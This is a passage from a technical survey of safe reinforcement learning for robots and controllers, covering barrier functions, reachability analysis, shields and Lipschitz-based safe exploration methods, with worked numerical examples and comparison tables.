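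Finding a valid barrier is harder if the robot cannot change its speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 25 centimetres to stop from 0.5 m/s. A barrier based on distance alone would let it get too close to the forbidden zone at full speed for any action to keep it out. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety conflicts with the limits of the motors. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) make a barrier easier to find in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* by deriving it from a set of states that the machine never has to leave. Control engineers have well-established methods for designing such sets.

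Small errors in the model need not be disastrous. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to dynamics that differ slightly from the model's equations. If a sloping floor pushes the wheeled robot towards the wall at 5 cm/s and the model omits the slope, the robot stops 5 cm from the wall instead of 10 cm.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

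Engineers who cannot think of a good barrier can compute the whole set of states from which harm is still avoidable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this by solving an equation for the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{w}V(s')\Big\}$$

Here $g(s)$ is the present margin (such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum), $w$ is a disturbance such as wind, and $s'$ is the next state. The computer sets $V=g$ everywhere and applies the formula until the values stop changing. If $V(s)$ is not negative, the machine can stay safe forever from $s$ under any disturbance within its limits. The filter needs to intervene only when an action would make $V$ negative. Reachability analysis computes $V$ from the equations without any failures, whereas JointSAC learns a similar quantity from experience.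 The calculation also yields the control law that keeps the machine safe, as *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) notes.

The standard method stores $V$ on a grid over all the state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. With 50 points per variable and eight bytes per value:

| State variables | Example | Cells | Memory |
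|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position and speed on a line | 2,500 | 20 kB |
| 4 | Cart balancing a pole | 6.25 million | 50 MB |
| 6 | Detailed vehicle model | $1.6\times10^{10}$ | 125 GB |
| 14 | Arm with seven joints | $6.1\times10^{23}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ TB |
| 17 | Simulated running robot | $7.6\times10^{28}$ | $6\times10^{17}$ TB |

The arm needs 14 variables because each of its seven joints has a position and a speed (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). If a machine can switch between modes of operation, the computation also grows with the square of the number of modes, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026).

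*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid-based calculations at five or six variables. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that a calculation for a vehicle with six variables took more than 115 hours on a powerful computer, even with a coarser grid. A robot that discovers obstacles as it drives would need a new solution every time its map changed. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) replaces the grid with random sampling and handled a simulated pursuit with 45 variables in 7.2 MB of memory. No grid solution exists at that size to compare the results with, so the test shows that the method scales but not that its answers are accurate enough to certify safety.

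### Model predictive shielding

A filter can also avoid the grid by checking only the state the machine is about to enter. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, does this for policies that have trained in a simulator. The shield relies on a backup policy, such as slamming on a car's brakes, and on a set of states in which that policy is certain to keep the machine safe. Before each action, the shield makes two predictions:

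1. It simulates the learned policy's action to find the next state.
2. From there it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps, to see whether the machine reaches the certified set without passing through an unsafe state.

If the simulated machine gets there, the real one carries out the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup policy, which must still work because the previous check confirmed it, takes over. Control returns to the learned policy as soon as its actions pass the check again, so a walking robot that has begun to slow down does not have to stop first.

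Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy, which can itself be trained with reinforcement learning, brings the machine to rest, and a simple controller then holds it there. The proof covers only the controller. A poor recovery policy makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe.

The test task was to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole balanced on it. The learned policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, stayed safe in runs of that length, but almost none of the states it visited in runs of 1,000 steps were safe. With a shield that checked 100 steps ahead, every state was safe at both run lengths. The shielded cart earned less reward than the unshielded one in the short runs, and the shielded cart hardly moved without the recovery policy.

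The four methods require different things from the engineer.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from temporal logic | A safety rule, a finite model that covers all possible behaviour, and sensors that identify the model's state | Solving the game | Looking up a table |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, a barrier that the machine can respect within its motors' limits, and $\kappa$ | Finding the barrier | A small quadratic program |
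| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, limits on actions and disturbances, and a margin for every hazard | Solving for $V$ on a grid | Looking up $V$ |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact dynamics without randomness, accurate obstacle positions, a backup policy, a certified set of states, and a start inside that set | Training the recovery policy and certifying the set | Up to $N$ simulated steps |

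### When the model is wrong

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a fixed point. A simple shield lets it accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards:

$$vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\ \le\ \text{distance left}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $A$ the acceleration, $B$ the braking rate and $T$ the time until the next decision. The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the third is the braking distance.

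Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s with $A=0.5$ m/s², $B=1$ m/s² and $T=1$ second. The left side is then about 230 metres, so with 260 metres left, the shield allows acceleration. But the track slopes downhill by 2%, which the model omits, and gravity adds about 0.2 m/s² to the train's acceleration. The train therefore accelerates at 0.7 m/s² and brakes at only 0.8 m/s², so it needs 288 metres to accelerate for one second and then stop. When the shield applies full braking one second later, the train still passes the stopping point at nearly 7 m/s. Had it braked at once, it would have stopped after 250 metres, so accelerating made the accident unavoidable. The shield's proof of safety was correct, but it assumed a level track.

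The engineer can prevent this by assuming the worst slope on the network. If that slope is 4%, the shield forbids acceleration from 384 metres onwards. On level track, that is 154 metres too early, so the train loses time on every approach. A fixed model therefore has to be built on the worst case for everything that varies, and each worst-case assumption restricts what the agent may do.

### Faster learning behind a shield

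Building a model can be worth the effort because the agent needs less data when it no longer tries actions that end in failure. For example, a shield that blocks the fatal corridors would get the robot through the ten junctions on its first attempt, instead of once in 1,024 attempts.

Alshiekh and colleagues found this effect in most of their experiments. Their shields took two seconds or less to compute for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank. In the tank, shielded agents reached the best policy significantly sooner than unshielded ones. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Part of the gain in the grid worlds came from updating the estimates for several actions at once. When the shield replaced an action, the agent could update its estimates for both the rejected action and its replacement.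 If the agent had submitted a ranked list of three actions, it could update the estimates for up to four. In an Atari game, shielding prevented violations but did not change how well the agent learned.

A shield that is too restrictive might exclude the best policy. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an agent learning behind a permissive enough shield ends up with the same long-run return as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, shielded agents had no violations during training and finished with returns at least as high as those of unshielded agents.

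The theorem does not help an engineer whose model is too crude for a permissive filter, as with the train whose model must assume a 4% slope everywhere. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

### Shields with unknown parameters

Feng and colleagues let the engineer write equations that contain unknown quantities, such as the slope of the track, and prove that the shield is safe for every value within certain limits. While the train runs, measurements tighten those limits and the shield allows more actions. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it already covers every value within the tighter limits.

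The limits must be statistically sound because sensors are noisy. Let $\omega_i$ be a measurement of the slope's effect at position $x_i$. If the effect changes by at most $k$ per metre and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect at position $x$ is at most

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k\,|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $z_\varepsilon$ is about 5.2 for $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$. With $\sigma=0.1$ m/s², a single measurement of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.72, which is worse than the 0.4 the engineer assumed from the start. Averaging 25 nearby measurements lowers it to about 0.3. If the slope hardly changes over the braking distance, the train may then accelerate until 329 metres before the stopping point instead of 384. Averaging over a longer stretch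 of track reduces the noise further but increases the terms with $k$.

Every such update uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, such as a total probability of $10^{-7}$ per episode. The agent can learn when to make an update and which measurements to average, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable measurements and cause the shield to treat a steep slope as flat.

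The table shows average returns from three training runs per method. A fixed shield uses only the initial limits.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
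| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The fixed shield reduced the agent's return by about a third or more in every task. The robot looking for the bridge could not succeed with the fixed shield, because it had no way to find out where crossing was safe. The adaptive shield recovered most of the lost return on the varied tracks, about half on the hilly route, and all or nearly all of it in the last two tasks.

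The shield increased training time by less than 15%. Tools proved 27 of the 32 required statements with little or no human help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. However, writing such models takes considerable skill. The engineer must also know the form of the equations, the steepest possible slope, how quickly the slope can change, and the distribution of the sensor noise.

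### ATACOM

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what the agent's actions mean, so that every action it can choose is a safe one. The engineer writes each constraint as $k(s)\le 0$. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$ that measures the room left, so that

$$k(s)+\mu=0$$

For the robot and the wall, $k(s)$ is 0.1 minus the distance in metres, and the slack $\mu$ is how far the robot still is from the ten-centimetre limit. All pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The agent chooses only a direction along this surface, and a controller turns that direction into motor commands. The controller also cancels any drift towards the limit and pushes the robot back if it crosses the limit.

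A further rule multiplies the rate of change of the slack $\mu$ by $e^{\beta\mu}-1$, so the slack changes more slowly as it shrinks. With $\beta=5$ per metre, this factor is about 21 times smaller at 3 centimetres from the limit than at 30. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, and the slack never reaches zero. The whole method needs only simple matrix operations at each step, whereas a barrier filter has to solve an optimisation problem.

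The original method slowed the robot whether it was moving toward a limit or away from it, so a robot close to a limit had trouble getting away. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected this with ATACOM-DC, presented in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. ATACOM-DC checks whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores any limits the action would move it away from. If the equations are perfect, the original safety guarantee still holds.

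Magliano and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated drone and on two simulated robot arms that play air hockey, with 15 training runs per experiment. ATACOM-DC learned faster on every task and generally committed fewer violations or about as many, except at the start of training. Soft Actor-Critic without the safety layer could not learn to play with the larger arm, which suggests that knowledge of the constraints can determine whether an agent learns a hard enough task. With ATACOM-DC, the arm still committed small violations during fast movements because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

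ATACOM reduces computation but needs much the same knowledge as a control barrier function. The engineer must supply the equations of motion and a formula for every constraint, although an extension of the method can learn the constraints from data.

### Hidden changes in the dynamics

Sometimes the engineer cannot specify which quantities will change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for Safety-Gymnasium robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity vary between episodes. The shield predicts the next state with a weighted sum of neural networks. The networks stay fixed while the shield keeps adjusting the sum's weights to fit the latest steps, which takes little computation.

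When the robot gets within a set distance of a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It subtracts a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors, then picks at random among the actions that look safest. If none looks safe, it takes the least bad one. This check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and the method added 5% to 45% to the computing time of an episode.

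Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with an extra term in training that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. The combination broke the constraint less often than six other algorithms while earning competitive returns, even though the other algorithms were given the true values of the hidden quantities. It also worked when those quantities fell outside the range used in training.

The guarantee is much weaker than that of Feng and colleagues. If a safe action always exists and the margins are right 98% of the time, the robot may still violate the safety constraint on 2% of its steps. That is 20 violations in a 1,000-step episode, not far below the usual budget of 25. The method also needs a million steps of earlier data to train the neural networks, plus a formula for how close the robot is to each hazard. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the shield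 in conditions that the earlier data hardly cover.

### Building the shield from data

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) builds a shield without equations of motion. The method uses data to learn where each action leads and how uncertain each prediction is. It then divides the states into cells and calculates lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one cell to another. These limits allow for noise, errors in the learned model and differences between states in the same cell. The method removes every action whose worst-case probability of breaking the safety rule, given these limits, is above a chosen threshold.

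The largest test used a simulated satellite with 35 modes of operation, such as charging its battery, sending data to the ground or photographing one of 32 targets. The shield had to keep the battery above 20% and the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, below a maximum speed. Reed and Lahijanian collected 125,000 one-minute samples for each mode, or more than eight years of operation in total. The calculation took 17 hours for six variables and 51,450 cells. When 1,000 simulated satellites chose their modes at random, all of them survived with the shield, but without it they all failed well before completing ten orbits.

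That shield guaranteed safety only for the next two minutes, with up to a 5% chance of failure, and in 20% of the cells it could not certify any action. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, it found no safe action in any cell. They suspect that the six variables leave out too much, such as the direction in which the wheels spin, but each added variable would multiply the number of cells. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, which the data cannot confirm. Feng and colleagues object to shields based on Gaussian processes, the family of statistical models that Reed and Lahijanian extend, because such assumptions are nearly impossible to check by experiment.

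## Expanding a region known to be safe

Engineers who cannot describe the hazards may still know a few states where the machine is safe and a limit on how abruptly safety can change from one state to the next. An agent can use this knowledge to explore carefully. It measures how safe its surroundings are, works out which nearby states must also be safe, and moves there to measure again.

### The certification rule

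Let $g(s)$ be a number that measures how safe state $s$ is, such as the thickness of the ice, and let $h$ be the lowest acceptable value. Suppose measurements show that $g$ is at least $l(s')$ at some state $s'$. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every state $s$ that satisfies

$$l(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h$$

is safe. The limit $L$ is a Lipschitz constant.

For example, let the threshold $h$ be 0 and the lower bound at the robot's cell be 0.35. The table shows the left side of the rule for the cells ahead under two settings of $L$. The last column gives the true values of $g$ if it is exactly 0.35 at the robot's cell and falls by 0.2 per cell.

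| Cells ahead | $L=0.1$ | $L=0.3$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.45 |

With $L=0.1$ the agent certifies three cells, two of which are unsafe. With $L=0.3$ it certifies only the next cell, which is safe. But too high a limit can stop exploration. If the lower bound were 0.25 instead of 0.35, $L=0.3$ would certify nothing, and an agent with no better cell to start from would never move.

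### Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

Measurements are noisy, so the agent needs a statistical method to obtain the lower bound $l$. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process. This is a model that turns a few measurements into an estimate for every point, along with a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that nearby points have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades, usually through a length scale. With a length scale of two cells, a typical kernel and one exact measurement of 1, the model gives:

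| Distance from the measurement | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 1 | 0 |
| 1 cell | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 cells | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 4 cells | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The measurement has almost no effect four cells away, so the estimate there stays close to its initial value of 0, with a standard deviation close to 1. The confidence interval at each point extends some number $\beta$ of standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and its lower end is $l$.

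Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best of many options, such as controller settings, without trying any whose value is below $h$. It starts from a safe seed and applies the certification rule. Among the certified options, it considers those that might be the best and those, called expanders, that might let it certify more. It then tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

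One test used recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from a standard algorithm without the safety rule fell below the threshold. Another test used recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to electrical stimulation, which can be painful at bad settings. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe settings, while the standard algorithm soon chose unsafe ones.

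### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can try any certified option next, but a robot has to travel through the states in between. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore added two conditions in their SafeMDP algorithm. A state joins the region the agent may visit only if the agent can reach it in one step from that region (reachability) and can return to the region through states that satisfy the certification rule (returnability). Moldovan and Abbeel had already required a way back, but their check required much more computation.

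A simulated Mars rover shows why both conditions matter. The terrain came from real elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and a safety threshold of 25 degrees left some margin. Since only uphill moves were dangerous, the rover could drive into a crater and then have no safe way out.

SafeMDP avoided the crater and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements. A version without the returnability condition soon got stuck. Another version kept that condition but had no safety threshold, so it treated every slope as passable. It drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe climb. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

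SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not optimize reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds this step with SNO-MDP, which first expands the certified region and then looks for the best policy inside it. The agent may visit only states in a pessimistic set, which are safe even in the worst plausible case. It also keeps an optimistic set, which adds states that might turn out to be safe.

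Mapping every safe state wastes time if the reward lies close to the start, so SNO-MDP has an optional early-stopping test. The agent plans by assuming the lowest plausible rewards inside the pessimistic set and the highest plausible rewards in the rest of the optimistic set. If the plan still keeps the agent inside the pessimistic set, the agent stops expanding that set and starts to collect reward.

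### How CoLSAFE-MDP works

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler estimator in CoLSAFE-MDP. The estimate for a state is a weighted average of all measurements within a distance $\lambda$ of it. CoLSAFE-MDP stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals for nearby states, so the time per measurement stays constant.

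If all $n$ measurements within that distance have equal weight, the confidence interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2S\sqrt{1+n}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $S$ the number of states and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. More data cannot remove the term $L\lambda$, which arises because the agent averages over neighbours whose true values may differ by that much. In the grid experiments of Murali and colleagues, $S=400$, $L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, $\sigma=0.04$ and $\delta=0.05$. With these values, the expression is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, and it never falls below 0.08.

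The agent repeats these steps:

1. It takes a noisy measurement of the safety and reward of its present state.
2. It updates the estimates and confidence intervals of nearby states. Each new interval keeps only its overlap with the earlier ones, so intervals never widen.
3. It applies the certification rule to the lower bounds to find the states that must be safe, and to the upper bounds to find those that might be.
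4. It discards states that it cannot reach in one step from the region it already had, or from which it could not return.
5. It looks at the boundary of the pessimistic set, where one more step would lead to a state that is possibly safe but not yet certified. It picks the boundary state whose safety is most uncertain and takes the shortest certified path there. If there is no such state, it goes to the most uncertain certified state instead.

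Once every interval in the certified region is narrow enough, the agent starts maximizing reward. It assumes each certified state gives the highest plausible reward, follows the best plan under that assumption, and corrects its estimates as it goes.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is safe, including those it visits while exploring. A safety budget, by contrast, limits only an average. The guarantee on reward is looser. If $\gamma=0.99$ and exploration stops when the intervals extend 0.1 on either side, the policy's total discounted reward may fall short of the best safe policy's by as much as 20. The highest possible total is 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

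The guaranteed limit on exploration time is also loose. For the 400-cell grid, with the same stopping rule and a longest path of 38 steps, the limit is about 1.5 million steps. In practice, exploration ends much sooner because each measurement also provides information about neighbouring cells.

### Results on grids and Martian terrain

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, using the early-stopping test. On 20×20 grids with random safety and reward values, neither method broke the constraint, and both found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP's computing time hardly grew between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

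The Martian terrain was a 40×40 grid in which slopes of more than 29 degrees made one-sixth of the cells unsafe.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Violations while seeking reward | 0 | 0 |
| Computing time, exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, seeking reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
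| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

Murali and colleagues write that their method certified nearly three times as many states as the baseline, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600, of which about 1,333 are safe. If 674 is correct, the true ratio is at most about two. The baseline is designed to stop expanding once it expects no further gain, although its lower reward suggests that it stopped too soon here. One violation is too few to show that the baseline is less safe in general.

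CoLSAFE-MDP saves computation but not environment steps. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands more cautiously and needs more iterations than the baseline. This may be a good trade for a rover with a weak processor, but if the machine has an ordinary computer, ten seconds of calculation is likely to be less of a burden than the extra driving.

### What the designers must know

CoLSAFE-MDP needs less prior knowledge than SNO-MDP because it does not use the constants that a Gaussian process requires. Designers must still supply the safe seed, the noise level and $L$. The agent must also know exactly where each action leads. A rover whose wheels slip could aim for a certified cell and slide into an uncertified one. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) removes the need to know the transitions but still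 requires a safe seed and known Lipschitz constants.

The safety measure is another form of prior knowledge. Like JointSAC, CoLSAFE-MDP needs a margin that shrinks as the robot approaches a hazard, rather than a cost of 0 or 1, and the margin must change gradually. If the margin is the distance to the edge of a staircase, $L=1$ by geometry, but the robot needs a sensor that can detect the edge from afar. The robot can easily measure the slope under its wheels, but the slope jumps from level to vertical at the edge, so there is no useful limit on how fast it changes.

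Nobody can derive $L$ for terrain from geometry in this way. Murali and colleagues used the same value, 0.08, for the random grids and for Mars. Their run without violations does not confirm that 0.08 was a true upper limit, because the agent may not have visited the places where safety changes faster. CoLSAFE-MDP also has no step for detecting a wrong value. In the example with $L=0.1$, a measurement at the next cell would show a drop of 0.2, but the algorithm would not withdraw the certificates it had already issued.

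### What happens when the constants are wrong

SafeOpt, SafeMDP and SNO-MDP also depend on $\beta$, the width of the confidence interval in standard deviations. In the theory, $\beta$ is derived from the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a number that grows when the function varies more strongly or more rapidly than the kernel implies.

The original formula for $\beta$ is too cautious to be of much use. With ten measurements, a 1% failure probability and an information gain of 1 from the data, the intervals extend more than 300 standard deviations on either side. Turchetta and colleagues therefore used a much smaller, fixed $\beta$ in the Mars test, and had to tune the model's other settings to get both safety and good exploration.

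Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how such shortcuts affect safety. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. In the table, performance is the value of the best option found, scaled from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

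| Algorithm and setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

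The settings that broke the constraint also performed better than the correct one, so a designer who judged them by performance would choose an unsafe setting. The averages understate the danger for a single user, who has one unknown function and cannot tell whether it is one of the bad cases. Doubling the assumed norm as a precaution kept every run safe, but more than two-thirds of the runs never began exploring. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a reliable limit on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge, so users cannot tell which guesses are cautious.

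### Two proposed repairs

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' solution. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe option to try next. For safety it uses the measurement itself, the largest possible noise $E$ and the Lipschitz constant. After a measurement $y$ at $s'$, it certifies every option $s$ with

$$y-E-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h$$

If the measurement is 0.37 and the noise is at most 0.02, the lower bound is 0.35, as in the earlier example. When both limits are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. A poorly chosen $\beta$ can make LoSBO search inefficiently but cannot make it unsafe. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole region it could safely reach.

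LoSBO's clean safety record depended on a correct $L$. Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is at least more intuitive to estimate from data than an RKHS norm, but Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating it requires trials that would already have to be safe. A later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests deriving $L$ from physics or a detailed simulator, both forms of prior knowledge.

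The other approach is to estimate the RKHS norm while the algorithm runs, as *PACSBO* (2024) proposed. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculate their norms, and choose a value near the top of the range. With 64 random functions, their theorem gives 99% confidence that the chosen value has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. They used the method to tune controllers in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

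The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. This replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions. The second guess may be better because the estimate can change with the data, but a real function unlike those in the family could still make the algorithm unsafe.

### Safe regions that the agent never finds

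Even with correct constants, the agent can miss safe states. Suppose a strip of thin ice divides the lake. With a correct $L$, the rule never certifies an unsafe cell, so no measurement on the near side can certify a cell in the strip. A cell directly behind the strip is even farther from the measurement, which makes the left side of the rule lower still, so it can't be certified either. The agent therefore never reaches the far shore, even if it is safe and holds all the reward.

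Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best option that an algorithm could safely reach from the seed, the initial set of options known to be safe. The guarantees of SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP have the same limit. Designers can add a safe state to the seed from a region that the algorithm could not otherwise reach safely, but a robot would also need a safe way to get there.

An agent may be unable to reach a region even if a safe path leads to it. Suppose the threshold is 0, $L$ is 0.1, and the path runs through a corridor where every cell has a true value of 0.05. The agent may be able to certify the first cell using a measurement from outside the corridor. But once it relies on measurements inside the corridor, its lower bound on a measured cell's value is at most 0.05. Subtracting $L$ gives at most −0.05 for the next cell, so the agent cannot certify that cell however often it measures.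 If the measurements were exact, halving $L$ would let the agent cross the corridor, but the designers would first need evidence that safety never changes faster than 0.05 per cell.

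## Starting from a safe policy and learning the dynamics

CoLSAFE-MDP requires exact knowledge of where each action leads, but few real machines are that predictable. An agent that does not know its own dynamics can still start safely if it is given a policy that satisfies the constraint. It runs that policy, learns how its actions change the state, and uses what it learns to work out which other policies are safe. OptPess-LP did this for environments with a finite number of states. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend the idea to continuous states, such as positions and speeds, where the agent can't count its visits to each state and has to generalise from similar ones.

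### A calibrated set of models

After $n$ episodes, the agent has a model that predicts the next state, $\mu_n(s,a)$, and expresses its epistemic uncertainty about that prediction as a standard deviation, $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The agent treats every function $f$ that stays close enough to the prediction as a possible description of the real dynamics:

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\quad\text{for every state and action}$$

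The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real dynamics satisfy this condition after every episode. Suppose the model predicts that a certain command moves the wheeled robot forward by 10 cm, with $\sigma_n=1$ cm and $\beta_n=2$. Any movement between 8 and 12 cm is then plausible. If more data reduce $\sigma_n$ to 0.25 cm and $\beta_n$ stays at 2, the range narrows to 9.5–10.5 cm.

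Like OptPess-LP, the agent combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward. Among the policies whose worst plausible cost is within the budget, it prefers the one with the highest plausible reward. With a budget of 5, it might have these options:

| Route | Plausible cost | Plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 0–1 | 4–5 |
| Past the sofa | 1–4 | 3–8 |
| Between the chairs | 2–9 | 6–12 |

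The agent drives past the sofa. On the way, it may learn how the robot handles tight turns, which could narrow the estimated cost of the route between the chairs to 2–4 and make that route acceptable. But if the detour were certain to give a reward of 9, the agent would take it every time, learn nothing about tight turns and never discover the better route. The agent therefore needs an incentive to gather data that enlarge the set of safe policies, even where it expects little reward.

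A Gaussian process gives a calibrated model if the engineers know an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues found this kind of bound hard to justify in practice.

### ActSafe explores first

In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), the agent ignores reward at first. It considers only policies that are safe in the worst case and picks the one whose states and actions have the greatest total uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward, still using only safe policies.

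The safe set begins with policies that somebody already knows to be safe. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some member $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

Here $P_n$ is the worst-case expected cost, and $D$ bounds how much two policies' costs can differ, given how differently they act. The rule resembles the one for certifying cells on the ice, but applies to policies. Because $D$ is hard to evaluate for continuous states, the practical version checks only that a policy's worst-case cost is within the budget.

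As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint in expectation in every episode and, after a finite number of episodes, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy it could safely reach. The guaranteed number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

With a Gaussian process model, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost. An exploration method without a safety rule and a variant of ActSafe that relied on the model's average prediction both incurred costs, but they earned more reward than ActSafe afterwards.

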